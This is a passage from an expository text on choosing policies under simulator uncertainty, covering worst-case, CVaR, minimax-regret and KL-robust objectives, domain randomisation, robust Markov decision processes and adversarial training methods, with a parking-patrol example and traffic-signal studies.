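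An office can avoid this result by using the evidence to revise the set before it takes the worst case. If a month without patrols goes well, the office can drop a simulator that gave this outcome almost no chance, and C may lose its lead. But the office then depends on its rule for dropping simulators, since an imperfect test never rules one out completely.

The worst case has a practical advantage over the other objectives because it needs only the order of the outcomes. Manski (2025) points out in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that converting all scores to another increasing scale, such as their square roots, cannot change the worst-case choice. Averages, CVaR and regret depend on the size of the differences between scores.

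### Averaging over the bad cases

CVaR became popular in finance as a replacement for value at risk, the loss that a portfolio has a stated probability of not exceeding. Value at risk doesn't measure how large the losses beyond that point may be. In the table, the corresponding cut-off for the worse half of A's scores is 8, and it would still be 8 if A's score in simulator 4 fell to minus 1,000. CVaR would fall, because it averages the results beyond the cut-off.

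Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to optimise it without first finding the cut-off for each candidate. Rewritten for scores instead of losses, with K equally weighted simulators and a worst fraction f, their formula is

CVaR_f(π) = max over a of { a − [1/(fK)] × Σ max(0, a − J_k(π)) }.

For policy B, a = 7 gives the maximum. Only simulator 4 falls short of 7, by 3 points, and the formula subtracts half of that to give 5.5. The optimiser can search over a and the policy at the same time. For a portfolio, whose return is a weighted sum of the returns on its assets, this search is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. A patrol policy's score seldom has such a simple form, because the policy changes next month's compliance and so affects later rewards. The formula still applies, but the search may stop at a policy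 that is better than similar policies but not the best overall.

The 1999 definition assumes a continuous distribution of losses. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* covers distributions made up of separate scenarios, where the cut-off may fall partway through the probability of one scenario. For example, the worst 30 per cent of four equally weighted simulators consists of the worst one and a fifth of the next. At that fraction, A scores 2.2, B 4.5 and C 5, so the office chooses C, whereas at 80 per cent it chooses A.

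CVaR also needs weights, because which outcomes make up the worst half depends on the probability given to each simulator. If the office adds a near-copy of simulator 4 and gives all five members equal weight, CVaR for the worst half becomes 2.4 for A, 4.6 for B and 5 for C. The choice changes from B to C, although the office has learned nothing new. Adding the near-copy also changes the choice under the equally weighted average from A to B, but the worst-case and minimax-regret choices stay the same.

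In some cases, the way the ensemble was produced determines the weights. Rockafellar and Uryasev's method needs only random samples from the distribution, not a formula for it, and an ensemble drawn from a Bayesian posterior provides them. If the members are models from different teams, equal weighting is a convention, and the office should check whether it would choose the same policy under other weights.

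### Minimising regret

A policy's regret in a simulator is the gap between its score and the best score any policy achieves there. The best score in simulator 4 is 5, so A, which scores 1, has a regret of 4. Staying with C looks safe in absolute terms but has a regret of 5 in simulator 1. The worst-case and regret rules rank policies the same way when the best achievable score is the same in every simulator.

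Savage introduced this form of the rule, but called the shortfall "loss" because he found "regret" too emotional. He defended the rule as a way to act on vague probabilities. Someone who chooses B can tell a critic that it is never more than 2 points below the best choice, whereas A can fall 4 points short. Savage found this argument convincing only when the smallest achievable maximum shortfall is low enough to accept and well below the maximum shortfall of the alternatives.

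He also gave cases where the rule goes wrong. One is an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that petrol engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Minimising the largest regret means tossing a coin over whether to accept, although almost anyone would have bet against obsolescence. In another case, a statistician estimates a share from 100,000 observations. The minimax estimate moves the observed share slightly towards one half, which lowers the largest expected squared error by about 0.6 per cent. But the observed share is more accurate unless the true share lies within about four percentage points of one half.

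Manski recommends minimax regret for public policy when a planner has no credible probabilities, because a policy with a small maximum regret is close to the best in every situation considered. He also shows that the rule favours dividing a population between two treatments when either might be better. Suppose the city could choose only between A and C. Applied to the table, his formula gives A a share equal to its largest advantage over C, divided by the sum of the two largest advantages:

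share of A = 5 / (5 + 4) = 56 per cent.

If the office assigns 56 per cent of its districts to A at random and the rest to C, the total score is 7.8 in simulator 1 and 2.8 in simulator 4. The largest regret is 2.2, compared with 4 for A alone and 5 for C alone. This assumes that each district responds only to its own patrols, which is false if drivers move their cars to a district with fewer patrols. Manski has also found the idea controversial when the treatments are for people, because it treats identical people differently. He answers that everyone starts with the same chance of each treatment, though he accepts that the results are unequal.

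Minimax regret can lead the office to choose a policy unlike any it has tried. Manski considered a doctor who has trial results for only some doses of a drug and assumes that a higher dose never reduces the benefit or the side effects. This assumption limits the possible effects of the untested doses. In examples with three or four possible doses, the doctor sometimes minimised the largest regret by choosing an untested one.

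Minimax regret may also fail to select a single decision rule. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) analyses choices where even unlimited data would leave the effects uncertain. It finds that when this uncertainty is large enough, infinitely many rules are minimax-regret optimal, and all of them randomise the choice for at least some data.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected that, under minimax regret, adding an option can change the order of the existing ones. Suppose someone proposes policy D, which scores 14, 2, 2 and 0. The best score in simulator 1 rises from 10 to 14, which raises B's largest regret from 2 to 6 and leaves A's at 4. The office now chooses A instead of B, although it does not intend to adopt D. Under the other three objectives, D would not affect the order of A, B and C, because each policy's score depends only on its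 own results.

Savage compared this change of choice to telling a butcher, "Seeing that you have geese, I'll take a duck instead of a chicken". He replied that minimax regret is a rule of thumb and is not meant to identify the best option. A group can have good reason to change its choice. If a committee is about to agree on chicken and then learns that goose is available, it may settle on duck as a new compromise. An ensemble built by several teams resembles such a committee, because the largest regret belongs to the team that would object most.

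The objection is more serious when an optimiser supplies the options. D's score of 14 may come from an error in simulator 1, in which case regret compares B with a score that no real policy could reach. To limit this, the office can fix its list of candidates before it computes regrets, and examine any policy that scores well in only one simulator. These steps cannot remove the problem entirely, because A's high scores may also come from errors. Savage himself became less favourable to the rule, and in his 1971 preface he listed minimax rules among the statistical methods he considered ill-founded.

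### Matching the objective to the decision

No objective is best on general principles alone. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, listed eight properties that a good criterion should have and noted that none of the common criteria has all eight. His refinement of minimax regret has them all only if the decision problem meets extra conditions.

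The weighted average suits decisions for which the office trusts its weights and can recover from a bad result. An example is a small change in patrol hours, within the range the records cover, when the simulators differ only in well-estimated parameters. If doubling a large loss makes it more than twice as bad, the office can include that in the utilities and still use the average.

Optimising for the worst case is easier to defend when the harm cannot be undone. If a county reopens its workplaces too early and people die, doing better in a later epidemic cannot make up for those deaths, so gains in the favourable simulators are a poor reason to take the risk.

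When the status quo is acceptable, the choice of rule depends on how much harm a failed change would do. Under the worst-case rule, the city will replace C only with a policy that scores above 5 in every simulator. This suits a service that already works and would be hard to repair. If the city can restore the old patrols within a month, minimax regret is the better choice, because it counts a missed improvement as a loss. Worst-case planning does not always favour the status quo. If the present patrols scored only 1 in every simulator, the worst-case choice would be B.

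CVaR fits the cases in between, where the office has rough weights, cares most about bad outcomes and doesn't want one extreme simulator to determine the choice of policy. If the office can't defend any weights, it could also look for a policy that reaches an acceptable score in as many simulators as possible. With a short list of candidate policies, the office can compute all the objectives from one table of scores, and it needs to choose an objective only if they lead to different policies.

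## Training one policy on randomised simulators

A table of scores is enough to compare three candidate policies, but a tax schedule or a tutoring program can take too many forms to list. The optimiser instead starts with one policy and improves it in small steps. Domain randomisation uses many simulators in this process by running the policy in a different one each time.

### A new simulator for every run

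To train a patrol policy in this way, the office gives each uncertain parameter a range and a probability distribution. It might assume that 100 extra patrol hours raise compliance by one to five percentage points, and that compliance falls by one to ten points a month without patrols. A training program then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a value for each parameter, which gives one simulator.
2. Run the current policy in it for five simulated years and add up the rewards.
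3. Repeat with new draws until there is a batch of runs.
4. Adjust the policy so that the choices that led to higher scores become more likely, and start the next batch.

The policy does not receive the drawn values, because nobody will know them in the real city.

Write ξ for one complete draw and p for the distribution of the draws. The average score of a batch is an unbiased estimate of

E_{ξ∼p}[ J_ξ(π) ],

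so the adjustments tend to raise this quantity, the policy's average score over all possible draws. *TransferLight* (2024), a method for training traffic signals on random road networks and traffic flows, has the same objective.

This is again the weighted average, with each simulator weighted by its probability of being drawn. If the office drew its four simulators equally often, training would favour policy A, which averages 7 but scores only 1 where compliance collapses. Longer training would estimate the average more precisely and still favour A, so domain randomisation offers no worst-case guarantee. It does reduce what the policy can gain from errors that only some simulators contain. But if every simulator contains the same error, the policy can exploit it as fully as in a single simulator.

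### Updating on the worst runs

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) introduced a small change to the loop, for simulated robots, that shifts the objective towards low-reward runs. The method draws 240 simulators and runs the policy once in each. It then sorts the runs by total reward and updates the policy on only the worst fraction f. With f = 0.1, the policy learns from 24 runs and the other 216 are discarded. With f = 1, the method is ordinary domain randomisation.

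The procedure approximately maximises CVaR, the average result over the worst fraction of cases. It is approximate partly because it sorts single runs, so an unlucky run in a favourable simulator may fall in the worst tenth while a lucky run in a harsh one is left out. An office with time to spare could run the policy several times in each simulator and sort the simulators by their average results.

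One of the test robots was a one-legged hopper that earns reward for moving forward without falling. Rajeswaran and colleagues varied its torso mass, the ground friction, and the damping and inertia of its joints. They trained each policy for 200 rounds and tested it on a grid of parameter values, with these results:

| Training | Mean reward | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
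| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Random simulators, all runs | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Random simulators, worst 10% of runs | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Random simulators, worst 5% of runs | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Randomisation alone nearly doubled the mean. Training on the worst tenth of the runs then more than doubled the 10th percentile but lowered the mean by 5 per cent. The 5th percentile rose less, by about a third. Training on only the worst 5 per cent, which left only twelve runs for each update, lowered both the mean and the 10th percentile and barely improved the 5th.

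Small values of f also made training unstable when Rajeswaran and colleagues used them from the start. A policy that learns only from its failures gets little evidence about what works. They therefore trained on all runs for the first 100 rounds and on only the worst fraction f for the remaining 100.

Another test used the same torso mass in every training simulator and changed it only during testing. The policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training had varied the mass too. A gait that is stable on slippery ground may well be stable under extra weight. The transport office has less reason to expect similar robustness, because a patrol schedule that copes with fast and slow decay may still fail when drivers warn one another by app.

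### What a policy gains from memory

A policy that uses only the current state must apply the same rule in every simulator that can produce that state. Suppose the city's drivers are either all compliant or all non-compliant, and the office thinks the two cases equally likely. If the drivers are compliant, 85 per cent obey the ban whether there are 100 or 400 patrol hours a month. If they are non-compliant, 85 per cent obey it with 400 hours and 55 per cent with 100. A month at 85 per cent is worth 10 points with 100 hours and 6 points with 400, because patrols cost money. A month at 55 per cent with 100 hours is worth 0 points. Compliance last month was 85 per cent, but the office has no record of how many hours were patrolled.

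| Policy over twelve months | Compliant drivers | Non-compliant drivers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100 hours | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| Always 400 hours | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| 400 hours only after a month at 55 per cent | 120 | 36 | 78 |
| With memory: 100 hours first, then adapt | 120 | 66 | 93 |
| Type known from the start | 120 | 72 | 96 |

The best rule without memory uses 400 patrol hours only after a bad month. With non-compliant drivers, it alternates between good and bad months, because it cuts the patrols again after a compliance reading of 85 per cent. That reading could come from compliant drivers or from non-compliant drivers responding to heavy patrols. A policy with a record of both patrol hours and compliance can use the first month as a test. If compliance falls to 55 per cent, it uses 400 hours for the rest of the year. On average, it scores only 3 points less than a policy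 given the driver type from the start.

The office does not have to program the test month explicitly. If the parameters stay fixed within each run and change between runs, a neural network with memory can get a higher reward by inferring them from what has happened so far, so training encourages it to do this. The office would lose this benefit if it redrew the parameters every simulated month, because past months would then carry no information about the next month's parameters.

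Memory could also help a program that makes a series of recommendations to the same person, because the person's responses to the first few are evidence about what to offer next. In *Sim2Rec*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) propose using simulators to optimise real users' long-term engagement with such recommender systems.

Memory does not protect a policy from an error that all the simulators share. The policy can use its observations to infer which simulator the real population most resembles, but its training includes no cases where a prediction shared by all of them is wrong. In the parking example, both simulators assume that the drivers' type never changes. If real drivers obey for two months and then notice that patrols are light, the policy will treat them as compliant at first. Its behaviour after that is hard to predict, because no such history occurred in training.

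### Randomised traffic signals

Traffic engineers have tested domain randomisation in detail. Their simulators model how drivers follow one another, brake and queue, and the policy chooses which road into the junction gets a green light.

Müller and Sabatelli (2023), in *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*, trained a signal controller for a junction in Lemgo, Germany, using the simulator SUMO. They drew new parameter values for each simulated hour. These covered drivers' speed, spacing and impatience, traffic volumes from 0.85 to 1.18 times the normal level, and sensors that missed up to 6 per cent of vehicles. They also switched at random between two car-following models, which are sets of equations for how one car follows another, so the simulations included some structural variation. They tested the controller in VISSIM, a simulator with a third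 car-following model and a more accurate map of the junction.

The same learning algorithm trained without randomisation produced an average queue of 13.7 metres. Randomisation shortened it by 26.6 per cent, to 10.0 metres. The longest wait in each lane fell by 33.7 per cent on average, from 206 to 137 seconds, while pedestrians waited about as long either way. The evidence comes from a single junction, and nobody tried the policy on the street.

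Müller and Sabatelli also tried meta-learning, which trains a policy so that a few further updates can adapt it to a new environment. Its overall score was better than that of domain randomisation, but pedestrians waited 42 per cent longer than with the unrandomised policy. The meta-learned policy learned nothing from hour-long runs, so they halved the length. Adapting it with five extra runs in VISSIM improved the score under two sensor settings but worsened it under the third, and the average across the three was slightly worse. Müller and Sabatelli suspect that sensor noise was the cause, since the updates relied on rewards computed from sensor readings.

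*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 remedies for the gap between simulation and reality on ten road networks in the United States, Germany and China. It trained traffic-signal policies in the simulator CityFlow and tested them in SUMO, which stood in for reality. Each of the 33 settings changed the sensors, how signals carry out commands, the driving behaviour or the objective. Methods that estimated what had changed generally worked better than methods, such as domain randomisation, meant to make the policy insensitive to the change.

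The clearest case was a delay between a command and the change of lights. Training a controller with the delay helped little if it still acted on current traffic. Controllers that predicted the traffic at the time the lights would change removed most of the loss. When driving behaviour changed, however, randomisation did about as well as estimating the driving parameters, and it needed no data from the test simulator, whereas estimation used 100 runs there.

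Al Rafi and colleagues found the largest losses under signal delays, whereas *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control* (2025) attributes the gap between simulated and real traffic mainly to differences in how vehicles move. An engineer who randomised only driving behaviour would have left out the most damaging difference that Al Rafi and colleagues tested. The transport office could make a similar mistake if it varied the drivers' response but assumed that patrol crews always turn up on the first of the month.

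### How wide to make the ranges

If the ranges are too narrow, the policy can still exploit the simulators. For example, the office might simulate compliance falling by one to three points a month without patrols, when it really falls by ten. Occasional bursts of enforcement would then look good in every simulator drawn.

The traffic studies chose very different ranges for the same quantities. Müller and Sabatelli drew cars' acceleration from a normal distribution with a mean of 2.5 metres per second squared and a standard deviation of 0.21. In Al Rafi and colleagues' snow setting, acceleration is 0.5, more than nine standard deviations below that mean. A policy trained on Müller and Sabatelli's distribution would almost never have encountered cars that accelerate so slowly.

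Al Rafi and colleagues trained with a much wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 1.36 around a mean of 2.63. About 6 per cent of its draws are as low as 0.5. Snow also weakens braking, and only about 8 per cent of the braking draws are as low as in the snow setting. Because the program drew the two values independently, both were that low in about one run in 200, or one or two of the 300 training runs. Wide ranges for single parameters can therefore leave a policy with almost no training on important combinations. The office can draw related parameters jointly, or add the combination as a separate scenario and choose how often it occurs.

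Wide ranges can worsen a policy's performance when the nominal simulator is nearly right. Al Rafi and colleagues added four levels of noise to the vehicle counts and measured how much longer journeys took in the test simulator than in the training one. With one of their two controllers, randomised training reduced this gap on only four of the ten networks at each of the two lower noise levels, but on eight and nine at the two higher levels. It cut the gap from 1,331 seconds to 17 at a junction in Bullhead City, Arizona, but raised it from 9 seconds to 78 at one in Ingolstadt.

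Randomisation helped most often at the two higher noise levels, which were outside the range used in training. The losses under mild noise may have occurred because the training draws also included broken detectors and very short detection zones, which could teach a policy to rely too little on its sensors when they work well. The individual figures are uncertain because Al Rafi and colleagues used only one random seed, and the Ingolstadt result varied widely between versions of the policy saved during training.

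Very wide ranges can also produce a policy that makes little use of what the office observes. If patrols might have no effect or a huge one, and the policy has no memory, the best average result may come from assigning 200 hours of patrols every month, whatever the state.

Training can fail outright when scores vary much more between simulators than between policies. Suppose one version of a policy scores 0.1 points higher than another on average, while scores vary between simulator draws with a standard deviation of 2. If the office uses separate draws for each version, it needs 3,200 runs of each for the difference to have a standard error of 0.05. If it tests both versions on the same draws, the shared variation cancels out. If the difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of 0.4, 64 draws are enough.

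The office can also start with narrow ranges and widen them once the policy performs well. To check whether the ranges have become too wide, it can train a separate policy on each of a few individual draws and compare its score with that of the policy trained across the ranges, on the same draw. If the latter scores much lower on every draw, this suggests that the ranges are too wide for a single memoryless rule, and that the office should give the policy a memory or collect data that narrow the ranges.

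## Optimising for the worst case: robust Markov decision processes and distributionally robust objectives

Domain randomisation maximises an average over simulators, so a policy can do very badly in a few of them and still rank first. In a robust Markov decision process, the decision maker knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set, and chooses the policy with the best worst case over that set. For each compliance band and number of patrol hours, the transport office lists all the probabilities it considers possible for next month, instead of one estimate. It then solves

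max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} J_P(π),

where P is a complete table of transition probabilities and 𝒫 is the uncertainty set. Textbooks describe the inner minimum as the choice of an adversary who knows the policy and picks the P that hurts it most. The adversary is only an aid to calculation, since real drivers are not trying to lower the office's score.

If the real city's probabilities lie in 𝒫, the real score cannot be below the computed minimum, but there is no such guarantee for a city outside the set. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that if a procedure estimates a set from data and that set contains the truth with 95 per cent probability, the resulting policy does no worse than its computed worst case with at least that probability.

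### The robust Bellman equation

Ordinary Markov decision processes are easy to solve because the optimiser can work on one state at a time. It gives each state s a value v(s), the highest expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards. In the robust version, the lowest expectation over the set replaces the ordinary one:

v(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s,a)} Σ_{s′} p(s′) × [ r(s,a,s′) + γ v(s′) ].

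Here 𝒫(s,a) is the set of possible distributions of the next state s′ after action a in state s. A backup is one computation of the right-hand side for a state.

Suppose that next month's compliance can be high, medium or low, worth 10, 4 and 0 points. With no patrols, the office's best estimate of the probabilities is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the expected score is 7.8. The adversary can change these probabilities by 0.4 in total absolute value, which means taking 0.2 from some outcomes and adding 0.2 to others. The most damaging change moves 0.2 from the best outcome to the worst. The probabilities become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the expected score falls to 5.8.

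This can change the office's decision. Suppose that 100 patrol hours reduce the value by 1.5 points and lead to the same three outcomes with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The nominal value is then 7.3, so an ordinary optimiser would select no patrols. But the office has three years of records for months with patrols, so it allows a total change of only 0.1 in these probabilities. The worst case with patrols is therefore 6.8, compared with 5.8 without them, and the office keeps its patrols.

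The office can solve the whole problem with robust value iteration. It starts with any guess for the five values, does a backup in every band, and repeats with the new values. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, credit Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) with showing that this method efficiently finds an optimal robust policy when the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. An optimal policy then needs neither memory nor random choices.

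The method converges because each sweep multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, 459 sweeps reduce the error at least a hundredfold. Each sweep for the parking problem solves twenty small minimisations, one for each combination of band and patrol level. With a limit on the total absolute change in probabilities, each minimisation only requires sorting the outcomes by value and moving probability from the highest-valued outcomes to the lowest.

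The calculation also produces the adversary's final choice of probabilities, which is itself a simulator. Grand-Clément proves that the robust policy is optimal for this simulator, so the office can examine the simulator to see what the policy guards against. If simulated compliance drops from above 90 per cent to below 60 in a single month, and nobody at the office believes that could happen, the set is too large.

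### Rectangularity

The backup finds the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. This is valid only if the adversary's choice for one state and action never restricts its choice for another, an assumption called rectangularity. The name comes from the rectangle, where any x within the horizontal limits can be paired with any y within the vertical limits.

The assumption has a weaker form, s-rectangularity, in which the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for the actions within a state may depend on one another. The best policy may then have to randomise. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a single unknown probability decides which of two actions pays off. Always taking the same action has a worst case of 0, while taking one 73 per cent of the time and the other 27 per cent has a worst case of 0.85. An office that can patrol only one of two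 streets, and doesn't know which one illegal parkers prefer, has a similar reason to choose at random.

Rectangularity makes the problem tractable because, when the office's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The adversary sees the same states, its actions are the permitted probabilities, and its reward is the negative of the office's reward. Ordinary decision processes are easy to solve partly because the decision maker can choose an action in each state independently of the others, and rectangularity lets the adversary choose probabilities in the same way.

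Without it, finding an optimal robust policy can be very hard. Goyal and Grand-Clement report that Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved the problem strongly NP-hard for general sets. No known method solves every problem in this class in a reasonable time as the problems grow, and most researchers believe that none exists. Even finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard.

Grand-Clément proves that finding the worst case can be at least as hard as deciding whether a map of towns and one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. In the proof, each town becomes a state, with a reward of 1 in the starting town and 0 elsewhere. The adversary chooses the probabilities of moving along the roads, but the probabilities of arriving in each town must also sum to 1, so its choices in one town limit its choices in others. It keeps the reward low by delaying the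 return to the start for as long as it can. The reward reaches its theoretical minimum only if the round trip exists, so a fast way to find the worst case would also solve the route problem, for which no fast general method is known.

An office with an ensemble can easily find the worst case of a given policy by running it in all four of its simulators, but the robust Bellman equation does not in general find the policy with the best worst case across those four. Grand-Clément proves that the equation gives the right value for every possible reward, starting point and discount factor only if the set, once all mixtures of its members are included, is s-rectangular. To use the equation anyway, the office must let the adversary combine simulator 1's prediction for one band with simulator 4's prediction for another. If the four simulators disagree about all twenty combinations of band and patrol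 level, the adversary can choose from 4²⁰, or about a trillion, different simulators, including the four that the teams proposed.

### The cost when one parameter appears everywhere

In a social model, one parameter often affects many states. For example, the deterrent effect of a fine matters in every band of compliance. A rectangular uncertainty set treats such a parameter as if it could take a different value in each state.

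Suppose that the share of drivers who comply, p, lies between 0.6 and 0.8. A policy earns a reward of p in the first period, from faster buses, and 1 − p in the second, from fines. Because p is the same in both periods, the total is exactly 1 whatever its value. But a rectangular adversary can set p to 0.6 in the first period and 0.8 in the second, which makes the worst case 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. If another policy gives 0.9 for certain, the office will choose it and lose 0.1 to guard against a change in p that cannot happen. The error doesn't average out over time. Over twelve periods that alternate in this way, the true total is 6 and the rectangular worst case is 4.8.

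If compliance can change between 0.6 and 0.8 from one period to the next, 0.8 is the correct answer. The office therefore has to decide whether it is uncertain about a fixed fact or a quantity that keeps changing. The effect of a fine on this year's drivers is closer to a fixed fact, while the weather's effect on parking changes every month.

A policy also gains from memory when the uncertainty is about a fixed fact, as it did with the two types of driver. Grand-Clément considers two simulators. In one, action 1 always leads to a good state and action 2 to a bad one, and in the other the effects are reversed. The best policy without memory chooses at random each time and earns 2.37 at a discount factor of 0.9. A policy that chooses at random once, remembers the result and acts on it from then on earns 4.29, whichever simulator is true. This advantage disappears if the adversary may also choose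 mixtures of the two simulators, because in an even mixture both actions lead to the good state half the time, so there is nothing to learn.

### Factor models

Goyal and Grand-Clement propose a set that keeps some of the connections between states. They write each distribution of the next state as a weighted average of a few common distributions, called factors:

P(s′ | s,a) = Σ_i u_i(s,a) × w_i(s′).

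The weights u_i are known and sum to 1 for each state and action, so only the factors w_i are uncertain. In the parking case, w₁ could be the distribution of next month's compliance if drivers notice the patrols, and w₂ the distribution if they don't. The weight u₁ is the chance that they notice, which rises with the number of patrol hours. The adversary now chooses two distributions instead of twenty, so if it makes compliance collapse after unnoticed patrols, it must do so in every band.

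The factors must still vary independently of one another. Any uncertainty set can be written in factor form if there are as many factors as combinations of state and action, so the form alone would leave the problem as hard as before. Goyal and Grand-Clement show that, with independent factors, a form of value iteration finds a deterministic optimal policy. They assume that rewards depend only on the current state and action. In their numerical examples, the factor policy scored better than the policy from an s-rectangular set in both the worst case and the nominal case. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) combines the two kinds of set for problems in which only some of the states share factors.

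A factor model requires the office to know the weights. If the office overestimates how often drivers notice a patrol, there may be no values of w₁ and w₂ in the set that come close to matching the real city. The model therefore reduces caution by adding an assumption about behaviour, which the office should check as carefully as any other part of its simulators.

### Changing the weights of whole simulators

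A shared parameter also stays consistent if the adversary can change only the weight on each simulator, not the simulator itself. In the example with p and 1 − p, every simulator with a fixed p scores 1, so any weighting of them also scores 1 and the false loss disappears.

This leads to a distributionally robust objective, the worst expected outcome over all probability distributions close to a reference distribution. Let ρ_k be the reference weight of simulator k and w_k the adversary's weight. A common measure of the distance between them is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

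D(w‖ρ) = Σ_k w_k log(w_k / ρ_k),

with natural logarithms. The office then maximises the lowest value of Σ_k w_k J_k(π) over all weights with D(w‖ρ) ≤ κ. At κ = 0 this is the ordinary average. With four equally weighted simulators, κ = log 4, or about 1.39, lets the adversary put all the weight on one of them, and the objective becomes the plain worst case.

Instead of a fixed limit, the office can charge the adversary a price t for each unit of divergence. The adversary then minimises Σ_k w_k J_k(π) + t·D(w‖ρ). Setting the derivative to zero gives weights proportional to ρ_k × exp(−J_k(π)/t), so a simulator gains weight when the policy does badly in it. Putting these weights back into the expression gives

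−t log Σ_k ρ_k exp(−J_k(π)/t) = −t log E[exp(−payoff/t)].

In economics this form is associated with Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who used it to model decision makers who distrust their own models. When t is small, the adversary is penalised only lightly for distortion, which makes the office cautious. With equal reference weights on the four simulators, this form gives policies A (bursts), B (light patrols) and C (present patrols) the following scores.

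| Price t | A | B | C | Policy chosen | Adversary's weight on simulator 4 under A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 4.69 | 5 | C | almost 100% |
| 2 | 3.66 | 5.86 | 5 | B | 94% |
| 50 | 6.87 | 6.48 | 5 | A | 28% |

The office chooses C when t is below about 0.7, B when t is between about 0.7 and about 11, and A when t is higher. Raising t therefore moves the objective from nearly the worst case to nearly the average. Because t has the same units as the scores, here hundreds of thousands of euros, an office that switches to thousands of euros must multiply t by 100.

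For large t, the formula is close to the average minus the variance divided by 2t. Policy A has an average of 7 and a variance of 12.5, so the approximation gives 6.875 at t = 50, while the exact figure is 6.872. The office therefore rewards a high average and penalises variation in the policy's score across simulators. The approximation fails at small t because the lowest score dominates.

The penalty and the limit κ are not interchangeable when the office compares policies. At t = 2, the adversary's weights have a divergence of 1.11 from the reference under policy A but only 0.33 under policy B. A penalised adversary distorts the weights more when distortion does more damage, while a fixed κ allows the same maximum divergence against every policy.

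KL divergence can also limit the adversary within a single backup, where it reweights next states instead of simulators. In the example with outcomes worth 10, 4 and 0, the shift to probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 has a divergence of 0.16. An adversary limited to that divergence would choose about 0.44, 0.30 and 0.26, which raises the probability of both the middle and worst outcomes and lowers the value to 5.6.

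But a KL adversary cannot give weight to an outcome that has zero probability under the reference, because the divergence would be infinite. With 100 patrol hours, the office's estimate gave low compliance zero probability. The adversary with a limit on total absolute change could still move 0.05 of probability to low compliance, but one with a KL limit could move none, however large the limit. Likewise, reweighting an ensemble cannot add behaviour that no member contains.

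### Training against an adversary

A simulator with thousands of people has far too many states for a table of values, so the policy is usually a neural network trained by trial and error. The adversary has to be trained in the same way. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a method from 2017, alternates between training the policy and training a second network that disturbs the simulation to lower the policy's reward.

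Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, let the adversary choose the simulator's parameters instead. They assume that the real system has fixed parameters during each run, so their worst case does not mix values as a rectangular set would. Translated to the parking problem, their method repeats these steps:

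1. Draw a set of parameters, such as the patrol effect and the rate at which compliance decays, and run the current policy with them.
2. Use the recorded runs to train a critic, a network that predicts the long-run score for any combination of state, action and parameters.
3. Adjust the policy to raise the predicted score under the parameters that currently look worst.
4. Adjust those worst-looking parameters in the opposite direction, to lower the score further.

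At first the draws cover the whole parameter range evenly, because the critic cannot identify the worst parameters until it has been trained on many different ones. Later the draws concentrate around the worst parameters found so far.

Using a single candidate for the worst case can fail in two ways. The adversary may settle on parameters that are worse than their neighbours but not the worst overall, so the policy becomes robust near those parameters and stays weak elsewhere. Training can also fail to converge. In the parking case, the policy might learn to cope with fast decay, the adversary might then switch to drivers who ignore patrols, and training on those drivers would undo what the policy had learned. Tanabe and colleagues therefore keep several candidates and train the policy on whichever is worst at the time. They replace a candidate with a random draw if it comes too close to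 another or is rarely the worst.

On 19 simulated robot tasks, the method's worst-case performance was competitive with or better than that of the baselines. However, it has no guarantee like that of robust value iteration. Its search may miss the true worst case, so the lowest score found in training is an upper bound on the policy's actual minimum over the set.

### RAPO

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) combines the two uses of KL divergence in a method called RAPO. One part reweights an ensemble of simulators, and the other reweights the next states within a run.

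In each round, the program runs the current policy in the nominal simulator and records the states and actions. For each recorded pair, it samples possible next states from the ensemble, drawing more often from simulators with more weight. A critic estimates the value of each next state, and the entropy formula combines these values into one cautious estimate. The multiplier in the formula varies with the state and action. Solving for it exactly each time would take too long, so a small network learns to predict it, subject to the KL limit. The program then updates the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using the cautious estimates in place of ordinary ones. Finally, it scores each simulator by the average value of the next states it predicts and raises the weights of those with low scores, within a second KL limit.

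Kim and Sreenath first tested RAPO on a simulated two-legged walker. They changed its mass, inertia, friction or motor strength to between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal value, while training covered only 0.8 to 1.2. RAPO scored about as well as plain PPO inside the training range, but outside it RAPO's scores declined modestly while PPO's collapsed. Removing either kind of reweighting made RAPO less robust, and removing both led to the steepest decline.

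The other test used a simulated drone that carries a load on a cable along a set path. In the harsh condition, the load weighed 0.5 kg and the cable was 1 metre long, both twice the largest values in training, and the random forces had twice their usual range. The table gives the average tracking error in centimetres and the share of flights that crashed. EPOpt is the method described earlier that trains on the worst runs.

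| Method | Crashes, harsh conditions | Error, harsh conditions | Error, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
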